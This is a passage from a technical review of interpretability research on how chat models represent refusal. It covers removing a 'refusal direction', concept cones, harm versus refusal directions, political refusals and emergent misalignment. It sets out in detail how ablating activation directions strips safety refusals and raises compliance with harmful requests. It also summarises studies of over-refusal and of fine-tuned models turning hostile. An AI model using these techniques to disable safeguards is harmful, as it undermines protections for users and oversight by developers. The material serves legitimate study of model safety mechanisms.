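| Yeo and colleagues, Llama | +0.01 / +0.03 | +0.08 / +0.12 |

Whether removing the direction does less damage than altering features depends on the model. In Llama, removing the direction did much less damage in both studies. In Gemma, altering features did less damage in three of the four comparisons. Yeo and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions. Removing the direction lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.6 points and Gemma's by 4.3, while altering features lowered Llama's by 4.1 and Gemma's by 0.8.

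Zhou and colleagues report that removing heads caused little loss on five general benchmarks. But compliance peaked when they removed about three heads, and removing more sometimes made the model write nonsense.

Even well-matched experiments would have trouble separating the effect of choosing a direction from the effect of intervening in more places. Ablating six heads deletes the whole output of those heads, while removing the direction everywhere deletes only one dimension from every component's output. Researchers couldn't match the coverage by deleting every component's whole output, because nothing of the model would be left. The direction can be removed from every component because this takes so little from each.

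Arditi reports that removing the direction matters only in a narrow range of layers, and that his group removed it everywhere for simplicity.

A cleaner experiment would remove only the direction from the outputs of a few heads. Comparing this with ablating the same heads entirely would show how much difference it makes to target the direction when the number of components is fixed. Researchers could then remove the direction from more heads and MLPs to see how much of the effect comes from reaching every component that writes along it.

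## How many directions refusal uses

Removing one direction can stop a behaviour that depends on several. Refusal might follow the "and" pattern that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, needing both a signal for "this is harmful" and a signal for "the user wants help with it". Removing either signal would then stop refusal, so if a researcher had found only one, it would seem to control refusal by itself. Refusal may therefore depend on other directions besides the one that Arditi and colleagues removed.

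### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for these other directions in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Difference-in-means can only find directions that separate two averages. They instead started from a random direction and adjusted it in small steps to meet three goals:

- Removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests.
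- Adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.
- Removing it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

Removing the directions they found disabled refusal about as well as removing the difference-in-means direction. On JailbreakBench, compliance reached 80.3% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 79.7% for difference-in-means, and 76.8% in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 79.1%. Gemma 2 9B also lost less on TruthfulQA, 4.4 points compared with 8.3 for difference-in-means. Some of the TruthfulQA loss that Arditi and colleagues reported may therefore come from their choice of direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

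Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for sets of directions called concept cones. A concept cone consists of every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because a negative weight would work against refusal. To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 random directions from it and removed them one at a time.

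Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but not every direction in the larger cones disabled refusal when removed. As the number of dimensions grew, the least effective directions became much worse, especially in small models. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 1,536 entries in its residual stream and the 14B model has 5,120, so the larger model may have more room for separate directions. Inducing refusal was easier, and in the Qwen models most directions still induced it in high-dimensional cones.

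Different directions in a cone also seem to work on somewhat different requests. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each request. This led to more compliance than keeping the best of several randomly sampled answers produced with a single direction, but the advantage disappeared as the number of draws grew.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

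Removing a direction doesn't change the amount along any perpendicular direction at that point in the model, but later layers can carry the effect into those directions. In an invented example, v = (1, 0), r = (0, 1), and a layer writes along each direction half of what it reads along the other. If the stream enters this layer as (4, 2) and each removal applies both before and after the layer, the results are as follows.

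| Direction removed | Stream the layer reads | The layer writes | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (5, 4) |
| v | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| r | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 0) |

Removing v lowers the final amount along r from 4 to 2, and removing r lowers the amount along v from 5 to 4, so the two directions are not independent even though they are perpendicular.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each in turn and measured the cosine between the residual stream and the remaining direction. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. Removing a perpendicular direction might therefore disable refusal only because it weakens the original direction, in which case counting the two as separate mechanisms would be misleading.

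The researchers propose a stricter test, which counts two directions as representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the stream and the other unchanged at every layer considered. They added this condition to their search and found several directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found earlier. Later directions disabled refusal less often, but still far more often than random ones did. In Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose steadily as the researchers removed more of the directions at once, and removing four raised it more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

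Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal, but a single mechanism could give similar results. Suppose a model refuses whenever the stream has more than 6 units along d = (0.71, 0.71), and a harmful request adds (7.1, 7.1) to the stream, which is about 10 units along d. Removing v, the first coordinate, leaves (0, 7.1), or about 5 units, so the model complies. Removing r, the second coordinate, has the same effect. Neither removal changes the amount along the other direction, and removing both leaves nothing. The two directions therefore appear independent and have additive effects, even though the model has only one refusal mechanism.

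This explanation becomes less plausible as the number of directions grows. Removing either of two perpendicular directions can take away half of the signal along d, but of five perpendicular directions, at least one removes no more than a fifth. If this explained why all five disable refusal, refusal would have to fail after losing only a fifth of its signal. The five-dimensional cones are therefore better evidence for several mechanisms than a pair of perpendicular directions would be, although the weak directions within the cones weaken this argument.

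The search may also have favoured similar directions, because its target answers and refusals came from the same models with the difference-in-means direction removed or added. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Cones concern refusals of harmful requests, but chat models also decline requests that are too vague to answer, that require abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

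In Gemma, the cosine between the directions for two categories is typically 0.4 to 0.6. It reaches 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, and falls to −0.06 for incomplete requests and XSTest, a set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Directions from different samples of the same category have cosines of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences.

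The overlap between categories is also substantial compared with that of two random directions, which would have a cosine near zero in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method may create some of this overlap, because ten of the 11 directions use harmless prompts from one shared pool, and so all ten subtractions use the same harmless average. The XSTest direction, which uses its own harmless prompts, has the lowest cosines with the categories for vague requests and missing abilities.

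The researchers added each direction at one layer while the models responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. With 10 of the 11 directions, every model refused at least 85% of both groups. The direction for incomplete requests was weaker in Llama and left Qwen's refusal rate roughly unchanged at half of the prompts.

The similarity results partly from the strength the researchers chose. When a model refuses almost everything, its refusal rate can't show differences between directions. At a lower strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. According to the paper's appendix, the directions produce nearly identical results at high strength but differ at moderate strength.

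The directions also changed which reasons appeared in refusals. When the researchers added the direction computed from requests that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests cited its limits as an AI. With the hate-speech direction, 72% cited safety or ethics. To check whether this reflected the kind of refusal rather than the topic, they rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic and computed new directions. In four of six cases, the reasons moved towards the intended kind. The largest change was from 6 to 26 answers out of 50.

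Shared SAE features may explain why different directions have similar effects. For each category, the researchers ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered harmless ones. Any two categories had at least 731 of their top 1,000 features in common. The paper also reports that between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, were on all 11 categories' top-1,000 lists. At least one set of counts must be wrong, because any feature on all 11 lists is also shared by every pair of lists, so the number shared by all 11 can't exceed the smallest number shared by two.

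If the pairwise overlaps are right, the 11 directions are largely different mixtures of the same features. But a shared feature doesn't necessarily have a single meaning. One feature seemed to represent requests to write harmful messages when the researchers looked at all the data, but it seemed to represent requests for unsupported media when they looked at only one category.

### Two conflicting removal experiments

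The paper's removal experiments appear to contradict each other. In one, the researchers removed a single "safety-derived" direction from each model and tested 47 prompts per category that Gemma normally refuses. Refusals of harmful requests mostly disappeared. In the four non-safety categories, the remaining refusal rate was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 according to the paper's text, but 0.11 to 0.49 in the full results.

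This suggests that non-safety refusals have a partly separate mechanism, but Llama still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety category, about as many as in some non-safety ones. The figures for Llama and Qwen are also hard to interpret because the prompts were chosen based on Gemma's behaviour, so either model might have answered some of them even before the removal.

In the other experiment, the researchers pooled prompts from all the categories and measured how many refusals changed to non-refusals after they removed each direction. The table also includes the median for the 11 category directions and figures from the paper's appendix.

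| Source of the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety category from WildGuardMix | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Median of the 11 categories | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Best of the 11 categories | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| "Mixed" prompts, main result | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Equal numbers from all 11 categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

The safety category's direction can't be the one removed in the earlier experiment. Removing the earlier direction eliminated 89% of Gemma's refusals in the same safety category and all of them in three other categories, whereas removing the safety category's direction eliminated only 1.8% of refusals in the pooled test. The paper doesn't identify the earlier direction. The closest match seems to be a direction from a different selection of WildGuardMix prompts. Removing it eliminated 95.7% of Gemma's safety refusals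 in the pooled test, close to the earlier direction's average of about 95%. On non-safety requests, the figures are further apart, at 25% for this direction and about 58% for the earlier one, so the identification is only a guess.

The label on the "mixed" result is also wrong, or at least misleading. The paper describes these prompts as drawn in equal numbers from all 11 categories, but according to the appendix, directions from such prompts did much worse on average. The 87.1% for Qwen matches the alternative selection from WildGuardMix, a single dataset. The figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five samples that the researchers had filtered further. Choosing the best sample inflates these two figures only slightly, since the five samples averaged 65.5% for Llama and 78.9% for Gemma.

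One direction can therefore eliminate most refusals in the pool, but the results don't support the paper's explanation that the prompts need to come from many categories. Two selections from the same safety dataset gave 12.5% and 87.1% in Qwen. Because the result depends so much on which prompts the researchers chose, it is weak evidence for different mechanisms when one category's direction doesn't eliminate other refusals.

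Removing some of these directions failed to stop refusals even in their own category. Adding the direction from requests for professional advice made Gemma refuse every test prompt, but removing it eliminated none of the pooled refusals, which included refusals to give such advice. All of Gemma's category directions came from one layer and token position, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose theirs from hundreds of candidates. A better choice of layer might have given a different result. Wollschläger and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure on the same model and reached 79.1% compliance with a difference-in-means direction.

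### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

It is hard to tell whether the refusal direction represents harm or refusal, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two by studying harmful requests that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B answer, and harmless ones that these models refuse.

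They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the request and the answer. At each position, they computed one average for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the harmful requests that the model answered and to the harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the answered harmful requests resembled the refused harmful ones. At the end of the template, they resembled the answered harmless ones. The refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The models thus seem to represent whether a request is harmful first, and whether to refuse it a few tokens later.

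Difference-in-means at these two positions gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

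Refusal rates alone can't show whether a model now classifies requests as harmful or is just more likely to refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

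This is stronger evidence than the low cosine, since perpendicular directions can still interact. It doesn't show exactly what the refusal direction represents. The direction might encode a general preference for negative words, for instance, but that would still be different from a judgement about harm.

Other studies also suggest that models detect harm separately from refusing. Yeo and colleagues found that harm features activate refusal features. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Sun (2026) divide refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. In *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra report that, across languages, when a model fails to refuse, harm can often still be read from its residual stream.

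Refusal and harmfulness may be less separate than having two directions suggests. If refusal had a single direction of its own, comparing refused with answered requests should give the same direction whether the requests were harmful or harmless. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes both comparisons in Gemma, just before the answer begins, and finds a cosine similarity of only 0.28 between the resulting directions. Either mistaken refusals differ internally from justified ones, or the comparisons also capture other differences between the prompts.

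Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a similar difference in Llama-3.1-8B. They studied refusals of harmless tasks that involve alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of a violent question. The average direction for these mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Removing the direction for harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 68% to 20%, but had less effect on mistaken refusals.

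Maskey and colleagues also report that mistaken refusals vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests. The mistaken refusals come from several tasks, and the model's activations form a separate cluster for each task, so some of the extra dimensions may reflect differences between tasks rather than additional directions that control refusal.

### One bottleneck or several directions

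Refusal might pass through a single bottleneck, one direction that combines signals about harm, vagueness and missing abilities. The model would then refuse based only on how large its activation is along that direction. This would explain why so many different directions, including the harmfulness direction, induce refusal when researchers add them, and why removing one well-chosen direction eliminates refusals in many categories. It doesn't easily explain the refusals that remain after the removal. In Gemma, removing the WildGuardMix direction eliminated 95.7% of the safety refusals but left three quarters of the non-safety refusals in the pooled test. The remaining refusals may not depend on the bottleneck, or the removed direction may differ slightly from it.

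Alternatively, refusal might depend on several directions that influence one another. The clearest evidence is that removing one refusal direction weakens a perpendicular one in later layers. The cones also fit this account if their directions aren't backups for each other. Removing one often stops refusal, so either the model must need several of them together, or removing one must weaken the others. Weakening is a harder explanation to apply to the representationally independent directions, because the researchers selected them not to affect each other in this way.

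A third possibility, which best fits the results for harmful requests, is that one direction carries most of the signal and smaller ones add to it. Removing the main direction eliminates most refusals but seldom all of them, directions found later in the search have smaller effects, and removing several together eliminates somewhat more refusals than removing one. Llama-2's refusals with its default system prompt could also depend on a smaller direction that the prompt strengthens. The evidence is weaker for requests that are vague or beyond a model's abilities, where a different direction may be the main one.

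Compliance rates alone can't show which of these accounts is right, because a model can stop refusing before its refusal signal is gone. Removing a direction that carries 70% of the signal may disable refusal as completely as removing one that carries all of it, even though the other 30% remains in directions that nobody has looked for.

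## Which other behaviours yield to removing one direction

Removing a single direction may work on refusal because refusal is unusually easy to remove. An ordinary chat model mostly settles on refusing or answering in its first few words, and it learns to refuse late in training. A behaviour that runs through a whole text, or that a model learned earlier, might not be removable in the same way. Several studies have removed directions for other behaviours, but they differ in where they removed them, whether they also tried removing random directions, and how they measured what remained of the behaviour.

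### Refusal after the last layer

*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) offers the closest comparison, because it tried to remove refusal and emotion from the same models in the same way. It edited the residual stream only after the last layer, where the remaining steps are to normalise the vector and convert it into logits. No later layer can compensate for an edit there. Every attention head reads the stream at an earlier point, so the edit can affect how the model processes other tokens only by changing which tokens the model generates.

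Directional ablation at this point amounts to a bias on the logits. The final matrix is linear, so subtracting part of the vector subtracts a matching amount from every logit:

new logits = c × (old logits − gate × footprint)

Passing the direction through the final matrix gives the footprint, which has one number for each token in the vocabulary. The footprint here also includes a constant that depends on the size of the stream. The gate is the cosine between the stream and the direction. The positive number c comes from the normalisation and doesn't change which token ranks first. The footprint is always the same, so only the gate determines how strongly the edit acts on a given token. The following example uses invented numbers and ignores c.

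| Next token | Old logit | Footprint | New logit, gate 0.6 | New logit, gate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I cannot") | 12 | 5 | 9 | 11.5 |
| "Here" | 10 | −2 | 11.2 | 10.2 |

With a gate of 0.6, "Here" becomes a more likely first word than "I", so the answer no longer opens with a refusal, but "I" is still more likely with a gate of 0.1.

Dang and Ngo tested the formula on eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It predicted the first token of the edited model's answer on 96.1% of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit lowers the logits of "I" and "cannot" and raises those of "Here" and "The". The next table shows how often three of the models complied with 240 harmful requests, with incoherent answers counted as failures to comply.

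| Model | Intact | Random direction removed | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 15.4% |

Arditi and colleagues didn't compare removing their direction with removing a random one. This table includes that comparison, but only for an edit after the last layer, and it shows that not every removal there disrupts refusal.

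In Llama-3.2-3B, 86% of the answers still opened with a refusal after the edit. Self-repair can't explain this, because no layers follow the edit. The cause seems to be using zero as the neutral value, a choice Marshall and colleagues had already questioned. In this model, harmful requests had an average cosine of 0.32 with the refusal direction, and harmless ones had −0.28. Setting the amount of the refusal direction to zero therefore moves a harmful request only about halfway to the harmless average. The edit changed the top-ranked first token for 8% of the harmful requests.

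Gemma-2-9B failed differently, with half of its answers collapsing into repetition. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of this broken text harmful, while Llama Guard 3, another widely used judge, labelled 98.3% of it harmful. The edited model's compliance rate under Llama Guard was 64.8% without a check for coherence and 15.8% with one. A comparison between behaviours can go wrong in the same way if the removal damages the text for one behaviour but not the other.

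### Refusals that return after the opening

Dang and Ngo used a modified version of the edit to study Gemma-2-9B without the repetition. This version removed the refusal from the opening, but 116 of the 240 answers then deflected, with a phrase like "Here's the thing" followed by an explanation that the request is harmful. Compliance stayed at about 14%, and deflection isn't the only reason, because more than a third of the answers must have been neither deflections nor successes.

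A test of only the first words would have counted these deflections as compliance. They show that a model can begin an answer as if it were complying and then not comply. The edit changes the first token, but every layer still processes the harmful request in the usual way when the model chooses each later token. The edit also has less to act on after the first token. In Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine with the modified refusal direction was 0.27 at the first token of the answer and between 0.09 and 0.13 afterwards.

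Dang and Ngo looked for a second direction that would remove the deflections. They found one that separated deflecting answers from complying ones. However, removing it alone left compliance near its original level, and switching between the two directions worked no better than using the first alone. They conclude that no single direction accounts for this later stage of refusal.

That conclusion holds at most for edits after the last layer. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a difference-in-means direction from the same model at every layer, it complied with 79% of requests. The two studies used different requests and scoring, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. Removing the direction at every layer changes what the earlier layers compute, so it can affect what causes the deflections as well as their wording. The deflections are therefore better evidence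 of the limits of editing after the last layer than of the limits of removing one direction.

### Emotion in stories

To compare emotions with refusal, Dang and Ngo estimated directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear from stories that implied an emotion without naming it. They then asked three models for stories whose main character feels one of these emotions, and removed that emotion's direction after the last layer. They used another model to classify the emotion each story conveyed.

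At standard strength, the share of stories judged to convey the emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points, averaged over the models, the emotions and three variants of the edit. Words for the emotion became 17% rarer. The directions seem reasonable, since the footprint for happiness in several models consists of words such as "joyful" and "delighted". Evidently, a language model can still convey happiness without such words, for example by describing a reunion at a railway station.

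Anger is the clearest example. Its direction was linked mainly to closing quotation marks, because characters in these stories expressed anger by shouting. With the direction removed, the model dropped the dialogue and expressed the anger in narration instead. Judges detected about as much anger as before, even with one version of the edit at triple strength.

Stronger edits had more effect on the other three emotions. Twice the standard strength lowered the judged emotion by about 11 points and left the text coherent. Three times the strength lowered it by 21 points, but in the worst case 55% of the texts became incoherent.

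Dang and Ngo attribute the contrast to whether a behaviour is decided at a few tokens or spread across a text. Refusal depends heavily on a few tokens at the start of the answer. If the edit changes those from "I cannot" to "Here is", the model continues from the new opening, which makes it more likely to answer. An emotion can be expressed anew in each sentence, and a small bias on each token leaves most of the choices unchanged. With the modified edit, removing a refusal direction changed the model's top-ranked token in 70% to 97% of cases, while removing an emotion direction changed it in 5% to 15%.

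Those two ranges are not quite comparable, because the researchers measured refusal where the answer begins and emotion at tokens sampled throughout a story. That difference is partly what the distinction is about, so the figures illustrate the distinction more than they test it.

Unlike the refusal task, the emotion task also requires the edit to overcome an explicit instruction, because the prompt asks for the emotion and the model can attend to that request at every token. Llama-2 kept refusing after the removal when its system prompt told it to avoid harmful content, and an instruction to write a sad story may similarly keep the story sad after the edit. Dang and Ngo also did not remove the emotion directions at earlier layers, where the model might still be determining what kind of story to write.

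### Asking for clarification

Behaviours other than refusal can also be fixed before a model begins to write. *From Behavior to Mechanism* studies requests with a slightly awkward premise, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama-3.3-70B answered 58 of 100 such requests and responded to the other 42 with clarifying questions, which the paper calls derails.

Before the model wrote its first word, a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt could predict whether the model would ask a question. Its accuracy was 87%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this accuracy reflects differences between the prompts rather than a decision by the model. A probe on a much smaller model, which hadn't written any of the responses, reached 72%, presumably because the requests that led to questions were more ambiguous.

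As the earlier comparison with random directions showed, removing one direction at all 80 layers stopped most of these derails. About two fifths of them remained in the first half of the requests and a fifth in the second, much more than the 1% of Llama-3 8B answers that contained a refusal phrase. In the first half, 14 requests stopped producing a derail and 2 started; in the second, 18 stopped and none started. Adding the direction at one layer raised the share of derails from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero.

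The sample is small and comes from one model, but the directions found from its two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the researchers probably found the same thing twice. Some of the remaining questions may be ones any careful assistant would ask, whatever its general tendency to seek clarification.

### Political refusals and lost facts

Refusals on topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party seem closely related to refusals of harmful requests, but the evidence that one direction controls them is weaker. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that removing a political direction eliminates these refusals in every model tested. In control tests on five models, removing sentiment, formality or random directions changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. The largest change was an increase, from 3 to 7 refusals out of 48.

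The size of the main effect depends heavily on the prompts used to compute the direction. In Qwen3-8B, a direction computed from questions about Tiananmen Square eliminated refusals on that topic, while one computed from eight different political topics lowered the refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. The Tiananmen result is less secure than it looks because half of the test questions had also been used to choose the strength of the edit. The paper repeats the test with ten fresh questions to rule out this problem, but the intact model refused none of them, so the repeat could not show whether the edit removes refusals.

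The other models rarely refused to begin with. When people classified 32 answers from GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini before and after the removal, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. A change of two answers could easily be noise, though the paper describes it as surgical removal of censorship.

A model can also control a political topic by slanting its answer, and the slant, like an emotion, is spread through the text. Qwen3.5-4B refused none of 16 Chinese-language questions, but an automated judge gave its answers the highest possible score for following the party's narrative. The removal experiments didn't include this model. If the distinction between early decisions and behaviours spread through a text is right, the model's slant should be harder to remove than a refusal.

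The closest thing to a test on factual knowledge comes from Qwen3-8B. With its political direction removed, the model stopped refusing but gave false answers, replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor and the Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. Only 1% of its answers were accurate. According to the paper, 72% named a wrong event or date, but its detailed results give 39% for wrong events and 20% for wrong dates, so the 72% probably includes the 14% of answers that lost the topic altogether.

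The paper's explanation is that this model stores facts about the events along the same direction as their political sensitivity. For comparison, removing a direction linked to safety refusals produced no wrong events, but the model refused or evaded 58% of the questions in that condition, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake. The political edits were also stronger than ordinary removal, and 19% of the answers were incoherent.

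Even if the explanation is right, the model may have failed to identify which event the question was about, rather than lost the facts about it. Asking for the same facts without the political cue, for example by giving the date or location, would help tell these apart.

It is harder to find a clear case where removing one direction fails to remove knowledge. The best candidate is Pythia-70M, which could still recite memorised text after Rupa and Andy removed a direction. However, they removed it at only one layer, and the direction may have marked a passage as familiar without storing any of its words. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* also reports that removing a direction for gender stereotypes changed nothing, but it used only eight stereotyped prompts and eight neutral ones.

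Facts are probably harder to remove this way than refusal. Refusal is mainly a choice between refusing and complying, which a single number can express. Knowing which sport each of a thousand athletes plays takes many separate associations, and a single direction can represent only a few of them. Removing a direction could suppress or scramble all the answers about sport without deleting the one association a researcher was targeting.

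### Sentiment in models without chat training

Before the work on refusal, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) removed a sentiment direction at every layer and token position of Pythia-2.8b, a model without chat training, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They tested the model on labelling film reviews as positive or negative, using only reviews it had labelled correctly before the removal. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give about 50%, so roughly a quarter of the ability survived. The logit difference between the right and the wrong label fell by 71%. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

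The researchers optimised this direction on simple made-up sentences until swapping the component along it changed the model's answers, instead of using difference-in-means. A direction chosen for its effect on the output has an advantage over one that only separates two averages, but this one still had to work on real reviews it wasn't fitted to.

Much of the sentiment information was at punctuation marks. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with the average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points. Almost all the information this task uses from the commas therefore seems to lie along one direction, even though the vectors have thousands of dimensions.

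An experiment on GPT-2 small comes close to a comparison still missing for refusal, between changing the whole output of a few heads and changing only the part along one direction. Tigges and colleagues traced a simple film-review task to nine attention heads. They replaced what these heads carried from the sentiment words with values from a sentence of the opposite sentiment. Replacing everything reversed the model's prediction in 97% of cases, while replacing only the part along the sentiment direction reversed it in 58%. When the same heads are changed, then, the direction accounts for most of the effect but not all of it. For refusal, the direction's advantage over a few heads may likewise come mainly from affecting more components.

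Removing a direction badly damaged the judgement of sentiment but hardly affected the expression of emotion. Sentiment and emotion are closely related, so the subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference. The tasks could explain it, since the sentiment task requires one label at one token, while a story conveys its emotion over hundreds of tokens. The method could also explain it, because the sentiment experiment removed the direction at every layer and the emotion experiment removed it only after the last one.

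### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful test of single-direction removal because, like refusal, it was recently learned through fine-tuning, but it affects the content of the whole answer rather than whether the model answers.

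Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models develop similar misalignment directions, and that intervening along them changes the models' behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds on this by ranking each fine-tuned model's attention heads by how much they write along the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were in the same locations in every model. Returning a model's top five heads to their original contributions reduced misaligned answers more than doing the same to random heads.

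In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a small set of directions rather than one. Nadaf found them in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning by having the model process the same answers twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference between the model's internal states reflects who seems to be speaking. Directions from four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, overlapped far more than random ones would.

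When Nadaf removed these directions at three layers throughout the harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, which had not been trained on the harmful examples, caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

This looks like the most complete removal, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples. The edit may have blocked learning from those examples altogether, rather than just keeping the behaviour from spreading to other topics. It also prevented a behaviour from forming, which may be easier than removing an existing one. Three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights after fine-tuning failed.

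Another experiment suggests that intervening at one layer can be enough to suppress this behaviour in a finished model. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), replacing the whole state at a single layer, for the token being generated, eliminated misalignment. All later layers were unchanged, so they evidently couldn't produce the behaviour without the signal from earlier layers. However, replacing the whole state is a much larger change than removing one direction.

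### Weighing the possible predictors

The table sets the main results side by side. The measures differ, so it can't rank the behaviours precisely.

| Behaviour | Where the removal applied | Effect of random directions | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests, Llama-3 8B | Every layer | Not tested | Refusal phrases in 1% of answers, down from 95% |
| Refusing harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B | After the last layer | At most 2 points in three other models | Refusals at the start of 86% of answers |
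| Asking for clarification, Llama-3.3-70B | Every layer | 21 to 19 derails, and 23 to 23 | 9 of 21 derails, and 5 of 23 |
| Political refusals, Qwen3-8B, direction from eight topics | One layer | At most 2.8 points | An 18.4% refusal rate, down from 23.6% |
| Judging sentiment, Pythia-2.8b | Every layer | Under 1% | 62% accuracy, down from 100%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Emotion in stories, three models | After the last layer | Not reported | All but 2.9 points of the judged emotion |
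| Emergent misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | Three layers, during fine-tuning | None | No misaligned answers, down from 27.7% |

Most of these results fit the idea that removing a direction works best on behaviours that depend on an early yes-or-no decision. Refusing, asking for clarification and labelling a review each depend on a choice at one or a few tokens, and removing a direction at every layer greatly reduced all three. Emotion involves no such choice and barely changed. But the choice of layers may also explain the difference, because every success with an early decision used every layer and the one clear failure used only the last. Removal after the last layer still affected refusal more than emotion, which favours the early-decision account. Llama-3.2-3B weakens that account, because refusal there was not easy to remove despite the early decision. The main exception is emergent misalignment,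 which runs through whole answers but still disappeared, although its removal took several directions and happened during training.

The number of components that write along the direction is a less useful predictor. At least eight heads write along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, and several heads contribute to sentiment and to emergent misalignment. Nobody seems to have counted the components involved in clarifying questions, political refusals or emotions, so we can't compare these successes with any failures. The number of components should matter mainly for component ablation, since removing a direction erases everything they write along it. The number of directions a behaviour can use should matter more.

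A behaviour can yield to removing one direction without having been installed by fine-tuning, as sentiment does in Pythia, which learned it from ordinary text. Fine-tuning may still matter by connecting a representation the model already has to a new behaviour. The base models that Arditi and colleagues examined represented harm along what later became the refusal direction, but they did not refuse, and the persona directions existed before the model became misaligned. The chat model Yi-1.5-9B seems to have the representation without the connection for political topics, since *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that it distinguished them internally but never refused them in English. A new connection might be easy to break because the rest of the model has had little training in which to depend on it or duplicate it. None of these studies tests that idea directly.

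Fine-tuning and early decisions are hard to separate because developers often use fine-tuning to teach models when to answer. Both kinds of refusal have both properties, and asking for clarification probably does too, while emotion in stories has neither. Sentiment has only an early decision and emergent misalignment has only fine-tuning, yet both yielded to removing one direction. This suggests that either property may be enough, or that the cause is something else, such as removing the direction before the model has finished using it. The most informative missing test would be to remove an emotion direction at every layer, because success would show that the earlier attempt failed because of where the edit was made.

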